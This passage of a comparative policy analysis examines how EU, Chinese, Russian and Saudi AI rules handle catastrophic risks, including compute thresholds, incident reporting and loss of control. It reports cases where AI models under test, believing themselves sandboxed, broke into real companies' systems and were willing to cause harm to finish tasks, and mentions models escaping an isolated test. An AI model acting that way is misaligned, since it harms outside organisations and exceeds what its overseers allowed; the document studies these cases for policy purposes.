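The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. One version of Sber's GigaChat, which Kuteynikov and Popovets cite, is named GigaChat3-702B-A36B because it has 702 billion parameters, of which about 36 billion are active. If Sber had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations for all the parameters and 3.2 × 10²⁴ for the active ones. The second figure is closer to the computation such training would use, and it is below the EU's presumption threshold.

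The formula also leaves out later training, so developers that do a lot of it will underestimate their total if they use only the formula. The Commission expects them to add the computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating private synthetic data, including data they discard. It accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission lets the developer leave the computation that went into the larger model out of the small model's official total, so the small model can be much more capable than that total suggests.

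Companies that modify other people's models can also stay below the threshold. According to Slaughter and May, a London law firm, a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the EU would not normally treat whoever did it as a provider. In Russia, too, a company that did this would have no security duties unless it held one of the special statuses.

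The EU's one advantage over the other frameworks is early warning. Developers must estimate total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. They can seek an exemption by arguing that the model will not be among the most capable, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, and the duties continue while it decides. The notice gives the size of the training run but no information about how the model will behave.

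### A model under test breaks into outside companies

In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases of this kind. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. The company later found a fourth case, from January.

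Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, found the three cases the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

These cases fall short of a full loss of control. The models stuck to the tasks the testers had set, did not hide their actions and did not try to evade oversight. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) expressed more concern about the cases than the company had in July, when it described them as closer to operational failures. It found that the models tended to misread evidence that the internet was real, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. When researchers recreated this kind of situation, the most worrying model took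 a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The next table shows what the rules would require if the same thing happened to a developer in each place now. In this table and the two later ones, what a legal text provides is in plain type and inferences are in italics.

| | Duty beforehand | Who must be told | Who can order a halt | Who can seek redress |
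|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | *Assess the risk during development, if the model later goes on sale* | *AI Office, within 5 days, if the developer signed the Code* | *Nobody has an express power before release* | *Victims, under civil and data protection law* |
| China | *Ethics review, for some projects* | No duty in the generative AI rules | *Police and regulators, under general powers* | *Victims, under civil law* |
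| Russia | None in the AI law | No duty in the AI law | *Police and courts, under general powers* | *Victims, under civil law* |
| Saudi Arabia | Voluntary risk assessment | Voluntary incident process | *Police and courts, under general powers* | *Victims, under civil and data protection law* |

The EU's answers depend on how a conflict between two texts is resolved. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and expect the provider to assess systemic risks from then on. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

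The conflict matters most for a model that never leaves the laboratory, such as the internal research model in one of Anthropic's cases. A European developer that never sold such a model would probably not count as its provider.

Article 2 does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. A lawyer for the victims could argue that a test on the open internet counts as real-world testing, whatever the testers intended. The argument is weak, because the Act's rules on real-world testing were written for trials of a system in its intended use, such as testing a hiring tool on real applicants. It might be stronger where testers had opened the connection on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

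A developer's duty to report to the AI Office depends on how the harm is classified. BCLP, a law firm, gives the Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. If breaking into other companies counts as such a breach, and the Code applies to tests, a developer that discovered the cases on 24 July would have had to report by 29 July. In its July account, Anthropic, which has signed the Code, lists the testing partner, the affected organisations and a software repository among those it told. It mentions no regulator, but may have reported privately. The Commission could not have fined a developer for missing the 29 July deadline, because its power to do so began on 2 August.

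A report filed on a short deadline would also have given the wrong explanation, since Anthropic revised its account in September. Later updates therefore matter as much as the first report, and they depend on good records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the signs leading up to an incident are easily lost or overwritten, which is why signatories must track and document them. Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them, and it found no worse case.

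Other laws fill some of the gap, but they mostly require the victims to report. A company whose customers' data leaks normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority in the EU or Saudi Arabia, and 24 hours in Russia. In China, rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. These periods start when the company learns of the breach. The victims in the Anthropic case had not noticed, so only the developer could have triggered the deadlines. Hacking offences also fill little of the gap, because they usually require intent and nobody had wanted the models to attack a real company.

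An assessor using the Saudi matrix could have identified the danger, but only by estimating its likelihood over a year, as the framework specifies, and not for a single test. In July, Anthropic reported six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An assessor considering a single test would call that "rare" and score it 1. But a laboratory that ran 141,006 tests in a year would almost certainly have at least one such run, which scores 4. If the impact is "high", or 3, the total rises from 3 to 12, and the risk from medium to high.

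### A public model gives real help towards a biological weapon

Suppose a company's staff discover that its public chatbot has given a user real help towards making a biological weapon. The user has not yet hurt anyone.

| | Duty beforehand | Who must be told | Who can order a halt | Who can seek redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce the risk, if the model has systemic risk | *Nobody under the Act until harm occurs* | The Commission | *Victims, under product liability or negligence law* |
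| China | Filing test, *which would probably miss the problem* | The authorities, with no fixed number of days | Regulators can suspend the service | *Victims, under civil law* |
| Russia | None without a special status, *and probably little with one* | No duty in the AI law | *Officials, by blocking the service under internet law* | *Victims, under civil law* |
| Saudi Arabia | Voluntary risk assessment | Voluntary incident process | *SDAIA, if it adopts its draft policy* | *Victims, under civil law* |

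The EU has the most demanding duties before release, because Article 55 and the Code make providers of the most capable models assess such risks. Its reporting rules are weaker, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The user has only obtained advice, so the company probably has no deadline for telling the AI Office. If people died, signatories would have ten days to report it. ALLAI notes that they have only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Ten days is a long time in an outbreak, although the Code also expects companies to report without undue delay.

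China's reporting duty starts earlier. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Making a biological weapon is illegal, so the duty would apply before anyone fell ill. Chinese officials could therefore learn about the user sooner than the AI Office would, even though the measures were written more with political content in mind than weapons.

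The EU's Digital Services Act may provide another route, because it requires hosting services to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, but a company could call the police without waiting for that question to be resolved.

China's framework is weaker before release, when the filing test concentrates on other risks. TC260's guidance covers biological weapons, but developers who ignore it break no rule. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, wrote that the guidance had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

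In Saudi Arabia, an assessor who put the chance of such help below 1% a year would again score the risk 4, or medium. The assessor might also overlook it, because the "harmful use" category, as Gowling WLG describes it, mentions disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks, but not weapons.

#### A smaller model with open weights

If the same help with weapons comes from the 70-billion model and its developer has published the weights, the developer would generally have no binding duty under AI rules in any of the four places to test the model for such help. The exceptions would be if the European Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk or a Chinese ethics committee intervened. In the EU the model falls below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and an open-source licence removes most of the documentation duties. In China the developer may have nothing to file if it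 runs no service. In Russia it has no security duties without a special status, and in Saudi Arabia the guidance leaves each organisation to assess its own use.

Designation may also become harder over time, because the EU ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. But a model's ability to help a poisoner does not shrink when a better model appears. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute partly addresses this, but not for a smaller model that learned from a larger one.

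Halting an open model is not really possible either. The Commission could order its developer to withdraw it, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

Criminal law applies to the user in every case. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and all EU member states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges them to prohibit such weapons on their territory. These prohibitions are aimed at the person who makes the weapon, and prosecuting a model's developer would normally require proof that the developer knew about the weapon.

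Victims in the EU will soon have a better claim against the developer. A revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove that the developer was at fault, but they must show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Showing causation will be difficult if the user also consulted textbooks. The directive does not cover free open-source software that a developer supplies outside a business. According to Firm.One, Russia's July law lets developers of sovereign and national models insure themselves against claims for harm but does not require it.

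### A security agency's own system harms many people

Suppose an intelligence agency builds an AI system to identify terrorist suspects. Because the system is faulty, officers detain thousands of innocent people, some of whom die in custody.

| | Duty beforehand | Who must be told | Who can order a halt | Who can seek redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None under the Act | *Whoever national law names* | *The agency, ministers or national courts* | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights |
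| China | None under the generative AI rules | *The agency's superiors* | *The agency's superiors* | Claimants apply first to the agency that harmed them |
| Russia | *Security duties for the developer, if the agency has to use a sovereign or national model* | No duty in the AI law | *The agency or the president* | *Civil courts* |
| Saudi Arabia | Voluntary risk assessment | Voluntary incident process | *The agency or its superiors* | Administrative courts, except for acts of sovereignty |

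The EU's exemption is explicit and would also cover a system the agency bought from a contractor. For military systems, Recital 24 of the EU AI Act refers to public international law, which includes the rules on the conduct of war. Those rules would not help people an agency detained in peacetime.

The boundary of the exemption is less clear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that officials will find it hard in practice to separate national security from public security. If the agency gave its list to ordinary police officers looking for burglars, the Act would apply to that use. But the duties for high-risk police systems do not start until December 2027, so until then most of the detainees' protection would come from other laws.

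Those other laws are fairly strong in the EU. National courts can order releases and award damages. All member states also accept the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints about security agencies. In 2021 it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. Russians cannot bring cases against Russia there over events after September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

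According to the Moskva news agency (2026), Russia's AI law allows other federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for AI in defence, state security, criminal investigation, public order, road safety, action against extremism, diplomacy and state administration. State administration could cover most of what a government does. The law does not exclude the security services outright, but the president can issue special rules without parliament, so a security agency's own superior could decide what it has to do.

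The law could still put one safeguard on a Russian agency's system that the EU's Act would not. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government may require sovereign or national models in sensitive areas such as government information systems. From March 2027 the developers of these models must secure them and document their limitations. Unless a special rule removed the documentation duty too, an agency that had to use one would receive this documentation, but the detainees would probably never see it.

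China's rules exclude the agency because it does not offer its system to the public. People harmed by unlawful official acts can claim under the State Compensation Law, but must normally apply first to the body responsible. An agency that denied its system was faulty would therefore be the first to judge the claim.

Under Saudi Arabia's guidance, which covers government bodies and private companies, the agency should assess its system and investigate the failure, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. The administrative courts, known as the Board of Grievances, can award compensation against public bodies but may not hear cases about acts of sovereignty, and a government would probably describe counter-terrorism as one.

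### Tests, state exemptions and missing rules

The rules largely don't cover internal testing because legislators attached most duties to a sale, a public service or a special status. A serious argument for not regulating tests is that developers find dangerous behaviour by testing, and a heavy duty on each test would make them test less. Anthropic searched its records without a clear legal obligation to do so, and a company that expected a fine for every discovery might not look as hard.

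The argument is stronger against fines than against reporting requirements. The outside organisations had the most to lose from the 2026 cases, and two of them learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to tell them. A law could require developers to tell victims and a regulator quickly, and protect those who report honest mistakes from punishment. European aviation law already gives pilots and engineers this kind of protection. The rule would need to apply to a company's models from the start of training, or the internal research model would again fall outside the law.

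Exempting the state raises a different problem, because the government that benefits from the exemption is the one that would have to end it. All four governments leave their security agencies largely outside their AI rules, but how they do it affects whether anyone can object. The EU's exemption is part of a published law that the Court of Justice can interpret narrowly. China's follows from what triggers its rules, so officials would have to write a new rule to cover the agencies. Russia's depends on special rules that the president can make, and Saudi Arabia's results from the lack of any penalty.

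The remaining gaps are risks that a framework does not mention. Civil, criminal and data protection law can make up for some of them, so a short AI law does not always leave people unprotected. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. They can provide compensation to a company whose data a model exposed, and they may help the families of detainees. They could do very little about an epidemic or a model that had already copied itself beyond its developer's reach, so the lack of a duty to test in advance is much more serious for those risks.

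## Does the protected party affect attention to catastrophic risk?

All four frameworks left large gaps in the three severe cases. Commentators often blame such gaps on the choice of whom to protect, though they disagree about which choice is worse. The evidence suggests that the protected party affects which dangers lead to binding duties more than which ones officials worry about. Other differences between the countries could explain much of this pattern.

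### Five arguments that it does

Rights-centred rules usually respond to identifiable victims, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims. If this is right, rights-centred regulators will notice catastrophic risk late, perhaps only after the first disaster.

State-centred governments might notice catastrophic risk sooner, because rulers who care most about staying in control have reason to fear a system that nobody can switch off, even if they care little about individuals. China offers some support for this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that the country needed early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. That July, Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned that people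 could lose control of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to a *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

A third argument reaches the opposite conclusion about the same governments. Companies have limited safety staff, who work first on whatever the regulator tests. State-centred regulators mostly test political content, so safety work shrinks to making models politically obedient. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, supports this. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the report found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, a difference that a state think tank had little reason to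 invent.

Governments that mainly protect the economy are also tempted to treat safety rules as an obstacle to adoption, because officials can see the losses from a delay but nobody can see the disaster that testing prevented. President Trump made a similar argument at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

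The last argument is that a state-centred framework counts harm to the state as a risk but mostly ignores harm the state causes, even though governments could cause some of the worst outcomes, for example with autonomous weapons or permanent mass surveillance. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) adds that the Chinese Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese models, so other countries import them when they adopt the models.

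### The EU and China over time

The EU came to pay more attention to catastrophic risk without changing whom it protects, so the protected party alone did not determine that attention. The Commission's 2021 proposal and the final Act of 2024 both protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But the proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, while the final Act has a chapter on them that includes systemic risk. The release of ChatGPT between the two explains the change better than any new idea of whom to protect.

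The charge that rights-centred rules arrive late is therefore partly right about the EU, but state-centred regulation in China was no faster. China responded to ChatGPT in 2023 with measures on services offered to the public. TC260's first framework, which discussed loss of control, was voluntary and came out in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force.

China's guidance changed quickly while the protected parties stayed the same. In September 2025, version 2.0 of the framework added a principle on preventing loss of control. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the preface attributes the update to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including stronger reasoning models and small, capable open models that are easy to deploy. Officials anywhere could observe these changes in the technology.

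By contrast, attention to catastrophic risk fell in the filing standard for public chatbots. The 2024 version mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons, but the main text of the 2025 version does not. The same government, protecting the same parties, therefore gave these dangers more attention in its guidance and less in the document that determines which chatbots can launch. The difference seems to have depended more on whether an assessor could check for a danger than on whom it threatened.

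China's attention to catastrophic risk has kept growing since then. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting, in March 2026. The vice-chairs include an official from a police ministry research institute. In September 2026 the newsletter ran a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

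China's emergency planning has the same gap between concern and requirements. Zhang and colleagues note that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to such incidents, but AI Safety in China found that the guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

### Two state-centred countries that diverge

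Russia is the best test of the claim that state-centred governments take loss of control seriously. Its leaders care about control at least as much as China's do, but they say little about losing control to a machine. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) identifies three recurring ideas in President Putin's public statements: that AI is a means of dominating others, that Western AI endangers Russian culture, and that AI will make the state run efficiently. Asmolov concludes that Russia presents AI as a matter of security and survival, not of ethics or rights.

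The threats Putin describes come from other countries. A foreign supplier might switch a model off or use it to influence Russians, and a rival country might get ahead. A domestic model that resisted its operators fits none of Asmolov's three ideas. The argument about state control therefore holds only if leaders also believe that AI itself could become a rival. Some of Xi's advisers evidently believe this, but there is little sign that Putin's do.

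Russia also weakens the argument that state-centred rules generally reduce safety to obedience. It gives catastrophic risk little attention, but its political test of models' values is voluntary and unfinished, so the test cannot yet have taken much effort away from other safety work.

In China, political tests came first, but work on frontier risks has grown alongside them. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Political testing evidently does not prevent other safety work, but companies have much less reason to finish or publish that work.

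### Governments as a source of harm

State-centred frameworks overlook harm by the state, but so does the EU's, which exempts military and national security systems. The main difference is in policing, where the EU AI Act restricts facial recognition while China's generative AI measures do not cover police use.

Chinese officials and scholars do discuss the subject. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for keeping weapon systems under human control and warns of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that a general AI law should stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies as well as private ones.

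Zhou also wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power would go further than anything in the EU AI Act, because it could also stop work in a laboratory. However, it would depend on the government to stop a project it might itself have ordered.

### Other explanations

Four other differences between countries might explain how much attention they give to catastrophic risk: whether they have frontier developers, whether their experts work with international safety researchers, how much they rely on foreign models, and how strongly they feel they are in a race.

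The comparison also includes California because it hosts the leading American developers and fits neither the state-centred nor the rights-centred label. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

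| | Binding rules mainly protect | Frontier developers | Ties to safety researchers | Reliance on foreign models | Binding duty on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Individuals | Few, behind the leaders | Strong | High | Assess and reduce the risk |
| California | The public | The leading ones | Strong | Low | Publish and follow a plan |
| China | The state and public order | Several, some months behind | Growing | Low | None |
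| Russia | The state and domestic industry | None | Weak | High | None |
| Saudi Arabia | The state and individuals | None | Limited | High | None |

The only two places with a binding duty, the EU and California, are the ones whose rules mainly protect people. This counts against the idea that state-centred governments are the most serious about loss of control, but it doesn't prove that protecting people causes such duties. Both places also have the strongest ties to safety researchers, and campaigners there can lobby legislators openly. The table's five cases are too few to separate the four explanations, which would have 16 possible combinations even if each had only two values.

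Having frontier developers seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to attend to catastrophic risk. The EU imposes the strictest duties, but most of the models it regulates are developed elsewhere. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, and France and Germany had ambitious developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A domestic industry can therefore make a government less willing to regulate even as it makes officials better informed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the US federal testing centre, which concentrates mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with South Korea's AI safety institute, whose mandate includes loss of control.

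Russia's lack of frontier developers is still a good explanation for its lack of interest in catastrophic risk. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes models such as GigaChat as niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Russia has little reason to fear the escape of models it cannot build. It is also short of money for research. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, report plans to cut spending on applied research by 43%, from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026.

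Ties to safety researchers fit the table better. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. At a new safety institute in China, the podcast's host saw presentations that credited American and British groups. Official Chinese guidance on loss of control expanded over the same period. The researchers may have persuaded the officials, or rapid progress in AI may have alarmed both groups. Russia has neither the papers nor the guidance, and Ignatov and Kerimi note that geopolitical tension leaves the BRICS countries as its main research partners.

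Ignatov and Kerimi point out that in many countries the officials who regulate AI previously worked on cyber policy, which often grew out of counter-terrorism. People with that background look for attackers. China assigned AI to its internet regulator, which looks for forbidden content, and the EU built its Act on product-safety law, which deals with defects. The choice of agency may therefore affect which dangers get attention as much as the protected party does. The two influences are hard to separate, because governments choose the agency partly according to whom they want to protect.

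Dependence on foreign models alone cannot explain the differences, since the EU, Russia and Saudi Arabia all depend on them. The EU can impose duties on American developers because they want access to its large market. Many of Russia's foreign suppliers have already left, so a strict safety law would mostly burden the domestic companies the government is trying to support.

Competition between states affects all of these governments, whatever they protect. China's framework puts innovation first among its principles, and Trump also cited innovation in arguing against global rules. But the EU and California adopted their duties under the same competition. Competition seems to explain why governments keep their commitments voluntary better than it explains why some ignore the danger altogether.

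### What experts believe

Experts disagree about catastrophic risk within countries as well as between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 international experts answered questions about 24 risks, saw the group's answers and could then revise their own. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks, and judged that the chance for several would remain at 10% or more even after practical safeguards.

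The study defines catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. A severe cyberattack or a stock market crash could meet the second condition without killing anyone, so these alarming figures do not mean that experts expect mass death. Zhang and colleagues use an even lower threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Governments that adopted these definitions could all claim to regulate catastrophic risk while preparing for very different events.

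*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. If so many specialists have not heard of a basic argument for catastrophic risk, officials may also be unaware of it for reasons unrelated to whom they protect.

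The evidence on loss of control leaves room for disagreement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios in October 2026, though it recommends more research to avoid both overreaction and inaction. The models that broke into outside companies that year stuck to their assigned tasks, so the break-ins do not refute this finding, but they do show that models can cause serious harm in tests their developers think are sealed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found no expert agreement on the likelihood of loss of control. It counted both people gradually handing control to AI and AI systems taking it as loss of control, and a regulator might worry about only one of these.

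CAICT's report is the nearest thing to a ranking by a state-centred government's own advisers. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. CAICT rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority. It rated loss of control "medium-low" because it judged the severity very high but the near-term likelihood low. It still recommended long-term monitoring and preparation.

Neither survey was designed to compare officials under different regimes. Asking regulators in Brussels, Beijing, Moscow and Riyadh to divide a fixed budget among the same list of risks would test the effect of the protected party much more directly than comparing laws.

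### What governments say abroad

Governments with very different domestic rules have signed the same warnings. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Russia. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined a ministerial statement that mentioned models evading human oversight, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China and the EU signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. None of these splits matches the division between state-centred and rights-centred governments.

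Votes at the United Nations are even weaker evidence about attitudes to risk, because they mostly concern the UN's authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach". The EU welcomed the panel, and China asked it to concentrate on helping countries build their capacity. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

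In November 2026 Russia introduced a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue, and a committee of the Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU, which had supported the panel, objected that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The resolution covers only non-military uses of AI in development, which leaves out the state uses that could do the most damage. A Russian diplomat quoted by Vesti presented it as a way for countries to build their digital future without dictation from a few states and corporations, again treating foreign domination as the danger.

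China's proposals mention more dangers. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, suggested that countries agree on emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending dangerous experiments. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. But the official summaries of the main sessions did not mention AI safety. China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, links this call to a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Wang observes that China's global framework stresses sovereignty and cooperation between states but makes no commitments on individual rights.

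Xi has become more direct about human control. At the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen that November. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of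 military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Involvement is a weaker standard than control, since a person who approves a target in two seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful forum because its members include the United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the EU. Russia and China could probably accept "human oversight" more easily than independent checks, which would let outsiders examine their companies' models.

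### Have the statements changed domestic duties?

There is little sign that international declarations have directly created binding duties. China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration three years ago, but none of them requires developers to test for loss of control. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which reverses the usual order. Waiting for international agreement could therefore delay domestic duties.

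Company promises have had more influence, at least indirectly. At the Seoul summit, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. But twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and the policies influenced the EU's Code and the laws of California and New York. Anthropic had published the first one eight months before the summit, so the summit spread an existing practice.

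Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Chinese regulators could avoid this problem by making such policies compulsory, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. They argue that the policies would fit the prevention and early warning phases of China's existing emergency system. Chinese officials could therefore require them without changing whom their rules protect.

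Talks between China and the United States face a further obstacle within each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy about AI risk, and that responsibility in China is similarly divided among ministries, police and army. Even if both presidents made a sincere promise, keeping it would require someone with the power to test a model and stop its release.

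### The case that framing matters little

A catastrophe would harm every protected party at once. A pandemic would kill individuals, wreck the economy and threaten the government's survival, so protecting any one of them is reason enough to prevent it. The EU's Code, California's law and China's framework support this view, since all three cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Suppose a year of extra testing costs the EU's economy €10 billion and cuts the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of all people by 0.01 percentage points. The EU has about 450 million people, and the world has about 8.2 billion.

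- A regulator that counts only Europeans expects to save 0.0001 × 45 million = 4,500 lives, at about €2.2 million each.
- A regulator that counts everyone expects to save 0.0001 × 820 million = 82,000 lives, at about €122,000 each.

European transport planners commonly value preventing a death at around €3 million, so both regulators would order the testing. Counting everyone makes the testing look 18 times more cost-effective, but estimates of the disaster's probability differ by far more. On this view, governments should argue less about whom to protect and more about how likely the disaster is.

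How regulators assess risk also matters more than whether they are labelled state-centred or rights-centred. CAICT ranked loss of control low because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The European Commission excluded hypothetical incidents when it reviewed its lists of banned and high-risk uses. Under the Saudi matrix, an unprecedented pandemic rates no higher than a weekly error in meeting minutes. Although these institutions protect different parties, they all give too little weight to unprecedented dangers because their methods similarly discount events that seem unlikely or have not happened before.

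If testing reduced the chance of the pandemic by only 0.001 percentage points, it would cost €22 million per life saved by the first regulator's count and €1.2 million by the second's. Only the second, which counts everyone, would order it. Counting everyone therefore matters for safeguards that are expensive or only slightly effective, and many early safeguards against loss of control may be both.

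The argument from shared interests is also weakest where a government's interests conflict with everyone else's. Developers and regulators depend on people who report bad news, but a state that treats embarrassing news as a threat to public order may punish those people. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later named COVID-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of the disease. The Chinese state had good reason to want early warning of an epidemic, but its local officials were enforcing rules against rumours. An engineer who publicised a dangerous model could be treated the same way in any country where the rules on public order are stricter than the rules on reporting danger.
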